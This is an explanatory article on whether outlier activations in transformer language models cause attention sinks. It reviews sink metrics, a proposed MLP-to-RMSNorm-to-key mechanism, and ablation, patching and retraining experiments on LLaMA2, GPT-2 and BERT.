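# Are outlier activations necessary for attention sinks? Ablation and patching experiments in transformers

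## What are outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks?

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and updates those lists layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. Tokens take in information from one another through a mechanism called attention. Researchers keep finding two peculiarities together in trained transformers. On a handful of tokens, a few of the numbers grow to thousands of times the usual size. These numbers are called massive activations. The same tokens also receive a large share of the model's attention, and are called attention sinks. The sink is most often the first token in the text, whatever word it is. Extreme values make it hard to store a model at low numerical precision, and several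 methods for running models efficiently on long texts depend on keeping the sink tokens in memory. The question here is whether the sinks depend on the massive activations or only occur alongside them.

### The parts of a transformer

The list of numbers that the model keeps for a token is a vector, and the running version of that vector, from the first layer to the last, is the token's residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP or feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. A block reads the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step for block $i$ as

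$$\mathbf{H}_{i+1} = \mathbf{H}_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{H}_i)),$$

where $\mathbf{H}_i$ has one row per token and $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the attention or MLP computation. Because blocks only ever add, a huge value that an early block writes into the stream stays there until some later block adds its negative.

RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size before the block reads it:

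$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} h_m^2}}\; g_j .$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $g_j$ is the learned gain for coordinate $j$. Doubling every coordinate of $\mathbf{h}$ leaves the output unchanged, and before the gain is applied, no output coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. Some models, such as Phi-2, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. In the pre-norm design, which most large language models follow, each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself is not rescaled and can grow without limit. A post-norm model rescales the stream after each addition.

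An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B. Each head multiplies a token's normalised vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})} .$$

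The head's output at token $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $A_{i,j}$. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$ because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. So the first token always attends to itself with weight 1, and every later token can attend to it. The weights in each row must add up to 1, even when a head has no useful information to retrieve. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, describe this constraint as the starting point of a widely discussed explanation of sinks, that the head must still put the weight it doesn't need on some token.

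### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these extreme values "massive activations" and gave them a working definition. (The 2026 paper has a different first author, also named Sun.) An activation is a single number, the value at one token and one coordinate of the residual stream. It counts as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude across all tokens and coordinates of the hidden state at that layer.

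They acknowledge that the definition is loose. For LLaMA2-7B, they list the five largest magnitudes in one hidden state as 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, against a median of 0.2. They count at most four massive activations in that model, although the fifth value also exceeds 100 and is nearly 800 times the median. The exact cutoff matters little, because the tenth-largest of the roughly 40,000 values in the hidden state has a magnitude of only about 46.

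In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first period or newline. A text therefore has four of them, or two if it contains no period or newline. Over 100 sequences, the two largest averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, so their values hardly depend on the text's content. The activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. LLaMA2-13B has them in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur on commas, "and" and "of".

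At the start of a text, massive activations depend mostly on a token's position rather than on which token it is. Sun and colleagues (2026), who call massive activations spikes, placed every vocabulary item of Llama 2 7B in first position and found a spike on 31,887 of the 32,000. The same items rarely produce one further along. This is also why many papers use "BOS token" for whatever token stands first, although strictly the term means a special beginning-of-sequence marker that some tokenisers put in front of the text. Sun and colleagues (2024) left the marker out of their main experiments. When they put it back, the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B and 13B kept their positions and coordinates, while some of those in Mixtral moved onto the marker.

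Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is large across many tokens, while a massive activation is a single value at one coordinate of one token. Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the Dettmers definition (magnitude above 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences) and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these shared a coordinate with a massive activation.

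"Outlier dimension" is the general term for any coordinate with values far above the rest, and it covers both cases. Such a broad term can mislead readers of ablation studies, because an experimenter who removes the coordinates that are large on most tokens could leave 1415 and 2533 untouched and learn nothing about massive activations.

### Attention sinks and their measures

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in 2023, after noticing that language models attend heavily to the opening tokens of a text regardless of their meaning. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives a great deal of attention but carries little information. A noun that gets high attention because a head links a pronoun to it is therefore not a sink. By this definition, sinks also occur outside chatbots, for instance on separator tokens in the older language model BERT and on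 background patches in image models.

The early evidence consisted of pictures of attention maps, which becomes unmanageable in a model with a thousand heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replaced the pictures with a number. For head $h$ in layer $l$ and a text of $T$ tokens, they average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and everything after it:

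$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}^{l,h}.$$

This is the sink score. The sink rate is then the share of heads, out of $H$ in each of $L$ layers, whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{I}\left(\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right),$$

with $\mathbb{I}$ equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the first token's rate on natural text was 92.5% in LLaMA2-7B, 99.0% in LLaMA3-8B and 77.0% in GPT2-XL. The formula is still in use: *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) restates it as its measure of sink strength. Some papers compute the rate for each layer instead of for the whole model.

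The threshold is a convention. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best one, and they chose 0.3 because it was strict and not too sensitive to the length of the text. It is still somewhat sensitive to length, so they fix $T$ at 64. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over every token it can see, token $i$ gives the first token a weight of $1/i$, and the first token's score is $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T)/T$. That score is 0.07 with 64 tokens, but with eight tokens it is 0.34, which is above the threshold, so the head counts as a sink.

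A more serious problem arises when someone compares the sink rate before and after intervening on a model. Suppose every head gives the first token an average weight of 0.31, and the intervention lowers each to 0.29. The sink rate drops from 1 to 0, although the attention pattern has barely changed. If every head instead falls from 0.95 to 0.31, the rate stays at 1 despite the large drop in attention to the first token.

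*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports the average attention to position 1 instead of using the threshold. The average covers all heads in layers 4 to 11 and includes only attention from tokens in the second half of the text, since early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. Unmodified GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, scores 0.563 on the paper's 40-token texts. Because the average changes smoothly, it is better for measuring partial effects. However, it doesn't show how attention is distributed across heads, since 0.563 could mean that every head gives the first token a little over half its attention or that about half the heads give it nearly all of theirs.

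Other threshold rules exist, and they do not agree. One that Su and colleagues present counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the mean over tokens by a large factor, for example 1,000. Each row of weights sums to 1, so the mean is exactly 1 and the most any token can receive is the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 64 tokens therefore cannot contain a sink. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) shows how much the count can depend on the threshold. Under a sink criterion from vision-language work, 10 to 15% of tokens in a 3-billion-parameter audio-visual model counted as sinks at a threshold of 20, but only about 0.1% or less did at 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, 6 to 8% still counted as sinks at 30.

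Finally, the usual measures cover only one position, so a sink rate of zero can mean that the sink disappeared, moved or multiplied. When Gu and colleagues fed models a single repeated token, the first-token sink rate in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B fell to zero, although massive activations remained. These models encode position only in the relation between queries and keys, so identical tokens end up with identical hidden states. Every copy then has massive activations, and the attention disperses among them. GPT2-XL, which adds a position vector to each token at the start, kept a rate of 62%.

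One remedy is to measure how unevenly attention is spread over all tokens, which doesn't require naming the sink in advance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) computes each token's share of the total attention in a head, then subtracts the normalised entropy of those shares from one. The result is 0 when all tokens receive the same amount and 1 when a single token receives everything. The paper uses this measure to identify a head in the small model Pythia 410M whose sink is not the first token. Most ablation studies, however, report the sink rate at position 1.

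### How closely the two go together

Sun and colleagues (2024) compared attention in LLaMA2-7B before and after massive activations appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the two tokens that carry them. One of these is the period, and a tendency to attend to the first token would not alone predict the attention it receives.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the relation between massive activations and attention sinks in six models, from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. At every layer, they recorded the norm (overall length) of the first token's vector and the share of heads that sink on that token. The norm is a fair proxy for massive activations because it sums squared coordinates, so a couple of giant ones dominate it. It typically increased by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers, and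 the sink rate rose sharply with it. In Gemma 7B, the first token's norm instead starts out large and the other tokens' norms shrink, which produces the same disparity.

To calculate the correlation, they standardised each curve, took the change from one layer to the next, and paired each change in norm with the change in sink rate one layer later. The lag makes sense because attention can only use the output of earlier blocks. The average correlation was 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across models.

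That correlation is moderate, and its square corresponds to about a third of the variance. It is low partly because nearly every layer in LLaMA3 8B has a very large first-token norm, which leaves almost no changes to correlate. The authors say this lowers the average and widens the spread. But each model also has only a few dozen layers, and the norm changes mostly in one or two of them, so the coefficient largely measures whether the norm and the sink rate jump at the same layers. It provides little information about the long plateau, where most of the sinks are. The authors report that sink rates there vary with the prompt while the massive activation is practically fixed, which suggests that something besides the size of the outlier helps determine the strength of the sink.

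Like the layer curves, training histories link large first-token norms to sinks. In Pythia 410M and 6.9B, both appear around step 1,000 of 143,000.

None of this establishes whether massive activations cause attention sinks or the reverse. An outlier that exists after layer 2 cannot be the effect of attention in layer 3 of the same pass, but that does not make it the cause. The first token sees only itself in every layer, so it is processed the same way whatever text follows. Both its massive activations and the attention it receives could stem from this, and heads could attend to it because of some other part of its vector. Over the course of training, the sink might even cause the outlier. Training adjusts early layers according to their effect on later ones, so if a place to put spare attention is useful in later layers, training may build the outlier to provide one.

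Testing whether outliers are necessary for attention sinks requires intervention, and there are two separate claims to test. Outliers are necessary in a trained model if removing them, with the model's weights otherwise fixed, removes the sink. They are necessary for the architecture if no model of that design, trained without outliers, forms sinks. For example, the sinks in LLaMA2-7B might depend entirely on coordinates 1415 and 2533, while a model of the same design, trained from scratch with those values held small, could form the same attention pattern through a different mechanism.

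## How could an outlier produce a sink, and where can an experiment break the chain?

Testing whether outliers cause sinks requires a hypothesis about how an outlier could affect the attention weights, because the hypothesis determines what to edit. The most detailed one for pre-norm models comes from Sun and colleagues (2026), who worked it out mainly in LLaMA2-7B and checked parts of it in other Llama and Qwen models. They propose that an early MLP block amplifies one direction in a token's vector into a few enormous values, which the residual stream carries forward. In their account, RMSNorm then turns the token's vector into nearly the same vector in every text, so its key is nearly the same too, and many heads have queries that score highly against that key. An experiment can break this chain at any link, and the choice of link determines what the experiment can show.

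### How an MLP block writes the outlier

The models in question use a type of MLP block called SwiGLU. For a normalised input vector $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, it computes

$$\mathcal{F}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) \odot (\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\right).$$

The matrices $\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}$ and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}$ each produce a longer list of intermediate numbers, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $x$ is large and negative.

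Because the block multiplies two linear functions of the same input, its output can grow with the square of that input. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP block of layer 2 writes the massive activations. Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through the model and found that, for the tokens with massive activations, SiLU barely changes the direction or length of the intermediate vector in this block. If SiLU is treated as the identity, output coordinate $k$ becomes a quadratic form:

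$$\mathcal{F}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}})_k \approx \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top \mathbf{U}_k \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top \mathbf{S}_k \tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \mathbf{U}_k = \mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}^\top \mathbf{D}_k \mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}, \qquad \mathbf{S}_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{U}_k + \mathbf{U}_k^\top).$$

Here $\mathbf{D}_k$ is a diagonal matrix with row $k$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ along its diagonal. Replacing $\mathbf{U}_k$ with its symmetric part $\mathbf{S}_k$ doesn't change the result, and it has the advantage that a symmetric matrix breaks down into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with its own gain (eigenvalue). In the coordinates that carry massive activations, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_\star$ is far larger than all the others. With $\mathbf{s}_\star$ as its unit eigenvector and $\theta$ as the angle between $\mathbf{s}_\star$ and the input,

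$$\mathcal{F}(\tilde{\mathbf{h}})_k \approx \lambda_\star (\mathbf{s}_\star^\top \tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2 = \lambda_\star\, d \cos^2\theta .$$

(The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which appears to be a slip, since the normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ and the formula squares the projection.) A token whose cosine with $\mathbf{s}_\star$ is twice as large therefore gets an output four times as large.

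The outlier coordinates share almost the same $\mathbf{s}_\star$, so they become large together, and their eigenvalues fix the ratio between them. The LLaMA2-7B magnitudes from Sun and colleagues (2024) fit this if the larger pair (2,622 and 1,547) is on one token and the smaller pair (802 and 477) is on another, because the ratios are then 1.69 and 1.68.

The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block acts on it as a fixed linear map. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), this map steers almost any token in first position towards $\mathbf{s}_\star$. Periods and newlines reach $\mathbf{s}_\star$ differently. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned gains of RMSNorm, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large in the early layers. In several heads, each of these tokens then attends mostly to itself, so it is processed much like a first token. For these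 tokens, a concentrated attention pattern comes before the outlier as well as after it.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this. They examined six models and found that SiLU was approximately the identity in only one. They attribute the outlier to a single coordinate of the MLP block's input, which in LLaMA-3.2-1B is coordinate 894. In one text of five random tokens, that coordinate was 8.8 on the first token, where every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude, and between −0.8 and 1.1 on the other four tokens. They then fed the block random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they swapped the largest entry into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

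Their derivation keeps SiLU. If one input coordinate has the value $x$ and the rest stay fixed, then for large positive $x$ the output approaches

$$x^2\,\mathbf{y}^\star, \qquad \mathbf{y}^\star = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \boldsymbol{\omega}_j,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$ is column $j$ of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ scaled to unit length. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the product of that column's original length and the gate and up weights that connect $x$ to intermediate unit $j$. It is zero if the gate weight is not positive, because SiLU then shuts the unit off. For coordinate 894, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients, and that column has the same shape as the massive activations.

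In both accounts the output grows quadratically, and the two largely coincide if $\mathbf{s}_\star$ points along a single coordinate. They differ in what happens when the input's sign is reversed. A pure quadratic form gives the same output for $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ and $-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, whereas with SiLU a reversed input activates a different set of intermediate units. Mao and colleagues report that the trigger works in only one direction in each model, which favours their version. This disagreement doesn't affect the later links in the chain, because they start from an outlier that is already in the stream.

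### From the stored value to the attention weight

After layer 2, the other blocks of LLaMA2-7B typically add values to the outlier coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. The MLP block of layer 31 then cancels the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. One edit right after layer 2 therefore changes the input to almost every later layer. An edit after layer 15 leaves the attention in layers 3 to 15 unchanged, so those layers can serve as a comparison within the same run.

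What RMSNorm does to the outliers can be worked out from the average values in LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507. Assume that both sit on one token, the first, and that each of the remaining 4,094 coordinates has the median magnitude of 0.2. The root-mean-square size of the vector is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094 \times 0.2^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4 .$$

If we ignore the learned gains, dividing by 46.4 turns the outliers into about 55 and −32 and an ordinary 0.2 into about 0.004. On a token without outliers, the same 0.2 would become 1. The normalised vector always has length 64, and here the 4,094 ordinary coordinates together contribute a length of only about 0.28, so the attention block receives what is practically a vector with two nonzero entries.

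The same arithmetic explains why the vector hardly varies. The second pair of massive activations, 802 and 477, is about a third the size of the first, but it also normalises to about 55 and 33, because RMSNorm discards the size of the pair and keeps the ratio between its two values, which is fixed. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine similarity between different outlier tokens approaches 1 after the block that writes the outliers, although their vectors differ before it.

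In each head, the key of such a token is

$$\mathbf{k} \approx 55\,\mathbf{w}_a - 32\,\mathbf{w}_b,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$ are the two rows of the key matrix that multiply the outlier coordinates. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which the formula omits.) A key in LLaMA2-7B has 128 entries, but the keys of these tokens lie in a space of one or two dimensions. Ordinary keys vary across many more.

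The last link is the query. A head forms a sink if the queries of ordinary tokens consistently have a higher dot product with this fixed key than with other keys. If they don't, the head attends elsewhere, even though the massive activation in its input is just as large. An outlier is therefore not enough to create a sink in every head, because the head's query and key matrices must also produce these higher dot products.

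The score of the sink token doesn't need to be extreme. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the scores of ordinary keys are mostly negative and those of the outlier tokens slightly positive. If the sink token scores $\Delta$ above $n$ other tokens that all have the same score, its attention weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + n e^{-\Delta}} .$$

With 63 other tokens, a lead of 5 gives a weight of 0.70, and a lead of 3 gives 0.24. Removing two fifths of the lead would therefore bring the head below the usual 0.3 threshold, so a falling sink rate doesn't by itself show that the outlier supplied the whole lead.

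The evidence for this last link is weaker than for the earlier ones. Sun and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with two-dimensional t-SNE plots of the queries and keys in one sink head and one non-sink head. The t-SNE method keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, and points that are close in such a plot do not necessarily have a high dot product. The order of the layers is consistent with the link, however. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations in Qwen3-4B emerge in layer 7 and that clear sinks appear in the layers after it.

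However, Shi and colleagues also mention a sink in layer 7. Attention runs before the MLP within a layer, so layer 7's MLP output cannot have caused that sink. They attribute the sink to a stable direction that the first token already has by then. If they are right, at least one layer has a sink that doesn't need the massive activation, and an average over all layers could hide this.

### Editing the value in the residual stream

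*Attention Sink in Transformers*, the survey by Su and colleagues, describes direct interventions on outliers as "compelling causal validation" of their role in sinks. How compelling these interventions are depends on what else they change. Removing something tests whether it is necessary, and adding it where it was absent tests whether it is sufficient. Ran-Milo and colleagues use both tests on GPT-2, along with control edits. Either result depends on the rest of the model, because the weights stay as trained.

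The most direct edit is to replace the outliers, two numbers on one token, at the layer where they first appear and let the forward pass continue. If setting them to zero (zero ablation) removes the sink, that is evidence that the trained model needs the outliers for the sink. It is not proof, partly because zeroing them also shrinks the denominator in RMSNorm, which enlarges the token's other coordinates. If the sink survives and no later block has written the outliers back, the model doesn't need them for the sink.

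Mean ablation removes only the variation between texts and leaves a massive value in place. If the sink were unchanged, that would show that it does not rely on this variation, but it could still need the outlier.

Clipping caps the values at a chosen size, so an experiment can vary how much it shrinks the outliers. If the outliers cause the sink, stronger clipping should weaken it more, but the chain predicts little change over a wide range of clipping levels. In the worked example, dividing both outliers by 100 lowers their values after RMSNorm only from 55 and −32 to about 51 and −30, while dividing them by 1,000 lowers those values to about 12 and −7. A clip that leaves the sink intact may therefore have been too mild to test the chain, so an experiment needs several levels to find where the sink begins to weaken.

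An experiment should also change only the size of the outlier. When Mao and colleagues drew their random inputs from distributions with progressively heavier tails, the largest output of the MLP block rose from about 40 to about 400. But a heavier tail also enlarges the other coordinates, so the comparison doesn't isolate coordinate 894. Their swaps into coordinates 0 and 1742 are better evidence that coordinate 894 matters, because each swap used the same random vector.

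The usual control for zero ablation is to zero an equal number of ordinary activations, as Sun and colleagues (2024) did with activations near the median magnitude. This rules out the possibility that any edit disrupts the model, but it is a very weak comparison. On the outlier token, zeroing two values of 0.2 changes the squared length of the vector by about one part in 100 million, whereas zeroing the outliers removes almost all of it. Sun and colleagues also measured the control's effect on the model's performance but not on its attention pattern.

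A better control matches the magnitude, for example by moving the values 2,557 and −1,507 to two other coordinates of the same token. RMSNorm would still produce a vector with two large entries, but different rows of the key matrix would multiply them. If the sink disappears, the particular coordinates matter. If it survives, it depends on the token having a few dominant values, whichever coordinates hold them.

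*Less is MoE* (2026), a paper on trimming language models for specialised domains, masked twelve outlier dimensions and found substantially less attention to the BOS token in the middle layers. It did not include such a control, and it acknowledges that removing any sufficiently large set of outliers might have had a similar effect, because it did not test other sets of comparable size. When it masked a much larger set, about 4.9% of all dimensions including the twelve, attention to the BOS token collapsed throughout the model. The larger mask is somewhat like a higher dose, but it adds many different dimensions at once, so the result can't show which of them support the sink.

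### Disabling what writes the outlier or what reads it

On the write side, an experimenter can remove the output of the MLP block that produces the outlier, or delete only a few of the block's weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ that Mao and colleagues identified would be an obvious target. If the sink disappears, it depended on something the block or the weights supplied. But an MLP block writes to thousands of coordinates on every token, so removing its entire output is weaker evidence about the outlier than deleting one column.

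Two controls help here. The first is to disable another early MLP block, or to delete weights of the same size in the same block. The second is a rescue, which disables the original block and then inserts the missing outlier values by hand. If the sink returns, it disappeared because the outliers were missing, not because the rest of the block's output was. Its return also shows that the outliers are sufficient, given everything else in that model. If the sink does not return, some other part of the block's output must matter as well.

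To test whether heads read the outlier through their keys, an experimenter can zero the entries of the key matrix that multiply the outlier coordinates. At least in the first edited layer, this leaves the residual stream, the RMSNorm denominator, the queries and the values unchanged. If the sink disappears there, the heads were identifying the token through those coordinates. This edit is more specific than zeroing the outlier activations themselves, which affects the queries, keys and values together.

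If the sink survives the edit, the result is harder to interpret. In the worked example, the outlier token's key would be almost zero after the edit, because its other coordinates have shrunk to about 0.004. Its score would then be close to zero too. Ordinary keys in LLaMA2-7B mostly score below zero, so the token could still get the largest attention weight. In that case the outlier would be helping to create the sink by shrinking the token's other coordinates, even though nothing uses the outlier's value directly.

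Ran-Milo and colleagues compare their read-side edit with one on randomly chosen coordinates. This control has the same weakness as the one for zero ablation, because the outlier token has small values at random coordinates and its key hardly depends on them. A stricter control would remove entries that contribute about as much to keys as the outlier coordinates do.

Shi and colleagues intervene slightly earlier, on the normalised vector that enters the attention block. In every layer after the outlier appears, they mask the first token's coordinates with the largest RMSNorm gains. This weakens the sink but doesn't eliminate it. They also masked random coordinates and those with the largest activations, but compared these alternatives by task performance. Task performance doesn't measure the sink's strength, so these comparisons cannot serve as controls for a claim about attention.

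Masking the attention scores is a different kind of experiment, although papers often describe it in similar causal terms. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, identified the positions that received the most attention in each head and subtracted 10,000 from their scores before the softmax, which reduced their attention weights to practically zero. Image quality did not measurably decline in the main tests. This result is evidence about whether the model needs its sinks, but it can't show what produces them, because the edit comes after every step in the chain from the outlier to the score.

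### Moving the outlier to another token

To test whether the outlier is sufficient to produce a sink, an experimenter can use activation patching to copy the massive values onto a token that normally has none. If later tokens begin to attend to that token, the values are enough to make it a sink in that model. If they don't, a sink may also require a particular position or some other part of the original token's vector.

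Copying the outlier to another token is a different test from moving it there. Copying gives two tokens similar keys, and they may split the attention, so the original sink can weaken even though its outlier is intact. Moving the outlier also removes it from the original token. If the sink then disappears from that token and appears at the new one, this single experiment supports both necessity and sufficiency.

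The control is again to transplant a vector of equal length that points in another direction. Without it, a new sink could appear simply because any very large vector on the token would produce one. Ran-Milo and colleagues address part of this problem by exchanging a component between two positions so that they remove as much as they add.

The outcome measure must also identify the sink's position. Sun and colleagues (2026) count a head as having a sink if any token in the first half of the text receives an average attention weight above 0.3. This is useful for comparing models whose sinks may form in different places, but it would be misleading in a transplant experiment, because a head whose sink moved from token 1 to token 10 of a 64-token text would count as having a sink both before and after.

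### Why retraining answers a different question

None of the edits above can establish whether outliers are necessary for sinks in this architecture. In a trained model, the key and query matrices have adapted to the coordinates where the outliers occur. Deleting the outliers while holding those matrices fixed prevents the model from learning another way to make one key score higher than the rest, as it might have done in training.

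A component can be necessary for the sink in one trained network even though other transformers form sinks without it. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2's sink depends on a learned query bias, on the first MLP block's transformation of the position vector, and on weights in the key projection. But many architectures form sinks without a query bias, and other studies have found sinks in transformers without MLP blocks and in transformers without positional encodings.

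Conversely, sinks might need outliers to form early in training but not later, once other parts of the vector also distinguish the first token. Removing the outliers from the finished model would then leave its sinks intact, even though no model of that design could have developed sinks without them. Evidence about whether a trained model needs outliers to keep its sinks therefore doesn't settle whether models need them to develop sinks, or vice versa.

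To test whether the architecture needs outliers to form sinks, researchers have to train a model in which outliers cannot develop and then check for sinks. A single model with clear sinks and no outliers is enough to show that it doesn't. A model with neither is much weaker evidence that it does, because the change may have removed whatever made sinks useful or simply made training less effective. The experiment therefore needs a baseline with the same data and training budget, similar language-modelling performance, and preferably several training runs with different random seeds.

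Sun and colleagues (2026) retrained models with altered normalisation and still found sinks, with much smaller outliers. This counts against the claim that transformers in general need massive activations. But normalisation is part of the chain described above, so a model that normalises differently may also form sinks differently. A stricter test for the standard pre-norm design would keep the architecture unchanged and prevent outliers by other means, such as penalising large residual values during training.

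## What happens when the outlier values are zeroed, averaged or clipped?

Researchers were deleting outlier coordinates from transformers before the terms "attention sink" and "massive activation" existed. Most wanted to know how much the model's performance would suffer, and only some also recorded what happened to attention. A model may lose its ability to predict text while its heads still attend to the first token, and some models, like the image generators described above, perform almost as well without their sinks. Performance measurements alone are therefore weak evidence of whether the sink needed the outlier.

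### Two coordinates in BERT

The earliest of these experiments used BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in masked words and lets every token attend to the tokens on both sides. BERT is a post-norm model, so each layer ends with a LayerNorm that multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where both parameters are at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, has two of them, 308 and 381. Setting their scaling factors and biases to zero in every layer changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it makes both coordinates zero for every token at the end of each layer.

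Disabling both coordinates raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct word, so that word's typical probability fell from about 10% to about 1%. Disabling random pairs of coordinates instead gave an average loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85.

Kovaleva and colleagues also ran a stricter control that accounted for parameter size. When they disabled the 24 pairs of scaling factor and bias with the largest biases anywhere in the network, the loss reached 3.42. When they chose the 24 pairs with the largest scaling factors instead, it reached 2.74. Large parameters therefore matter in general, but disabling the same two coordinates throughout the network raises the loss more.

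Further training repaired most of the damage. On a standard set of language-understanding tests, disabling both coordinates after fine-tuning lowered scores by 8.6 to 44.1 points. When the coordinates were disabled before fine-tuning, scores ended at most 2.9 points below the normal model's. This is an early sign that a trained model can depend heavily on coordinates that it could be trained to work without. But this result concerns test scores, and Kovaleva and colleagues did not measure attention.

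Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the ablation and also examined attention. A sink appears as a vertical bar in an attention map with one row per attending token, because nearly every row puts weight in the same column. According to Su and colleagues, early heads in BERT often attend to the special token that opens the input, middle heads to the separator tokens at the ends of sentences, and deep heads to periods. Puccetti and colleagues ran one pair of sentences through BERT-base, with and without coordinates 308 and 381, and compared the 12 heads of layer 10. Without the two coordinates, the vertical bars vanished. Diagonal patterns already present in the full model looked stronger because the softmax gave them the weight that the bars had lost.

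This is the most direct evidence from BERT that outlier dimensions support sinks, but it is limited to one text and one layer, and the figure has no attention map for a model with two random coordinates removed. The edit also applies to every layer, so the input to layer 10 had passed through the earlier edits. The edits badly damaged the model (accuracy on the task that supplied the sentences fell from 84.5% to 58.4%), and heads in a damaged model could stop attending to separators for many reasons. One advantage over zeroing a coordinate in a pre-norm model is that BERT's attention takes LayerNorm's output directly as input, so setting one coordinate to zero does not enlarge the others before the next attention block.

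To check that the example was typical, Puccetti and colleagues ran 1,500 sequences through BERT and correlated the average attention each token receives with the token's magnitude in coordinate 308 or 381. The correlation was close to zero for random coordinates and higher on average for the two outlier coordinates, though it was negative in some of the first and last layers. They take this to confirm that the pattern in the example is common. However, they must have used the intact model, since both coordinates are zero in the edited one. The test therefore shows that the outliers and the attention occur together, but not that removing the outliers removes the attention. Token frequency could account for both. The paper also reports that magnitudes in these coordinates correlate with how often a token occurs in the training data, and separators and punctuation marks are among the most frequent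 tokens.

The outliers in both studies also differ in kind from massive activations. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally high magnitudes in the two coordinates on up to 95% of tokens, so these coordinates are outlier features.

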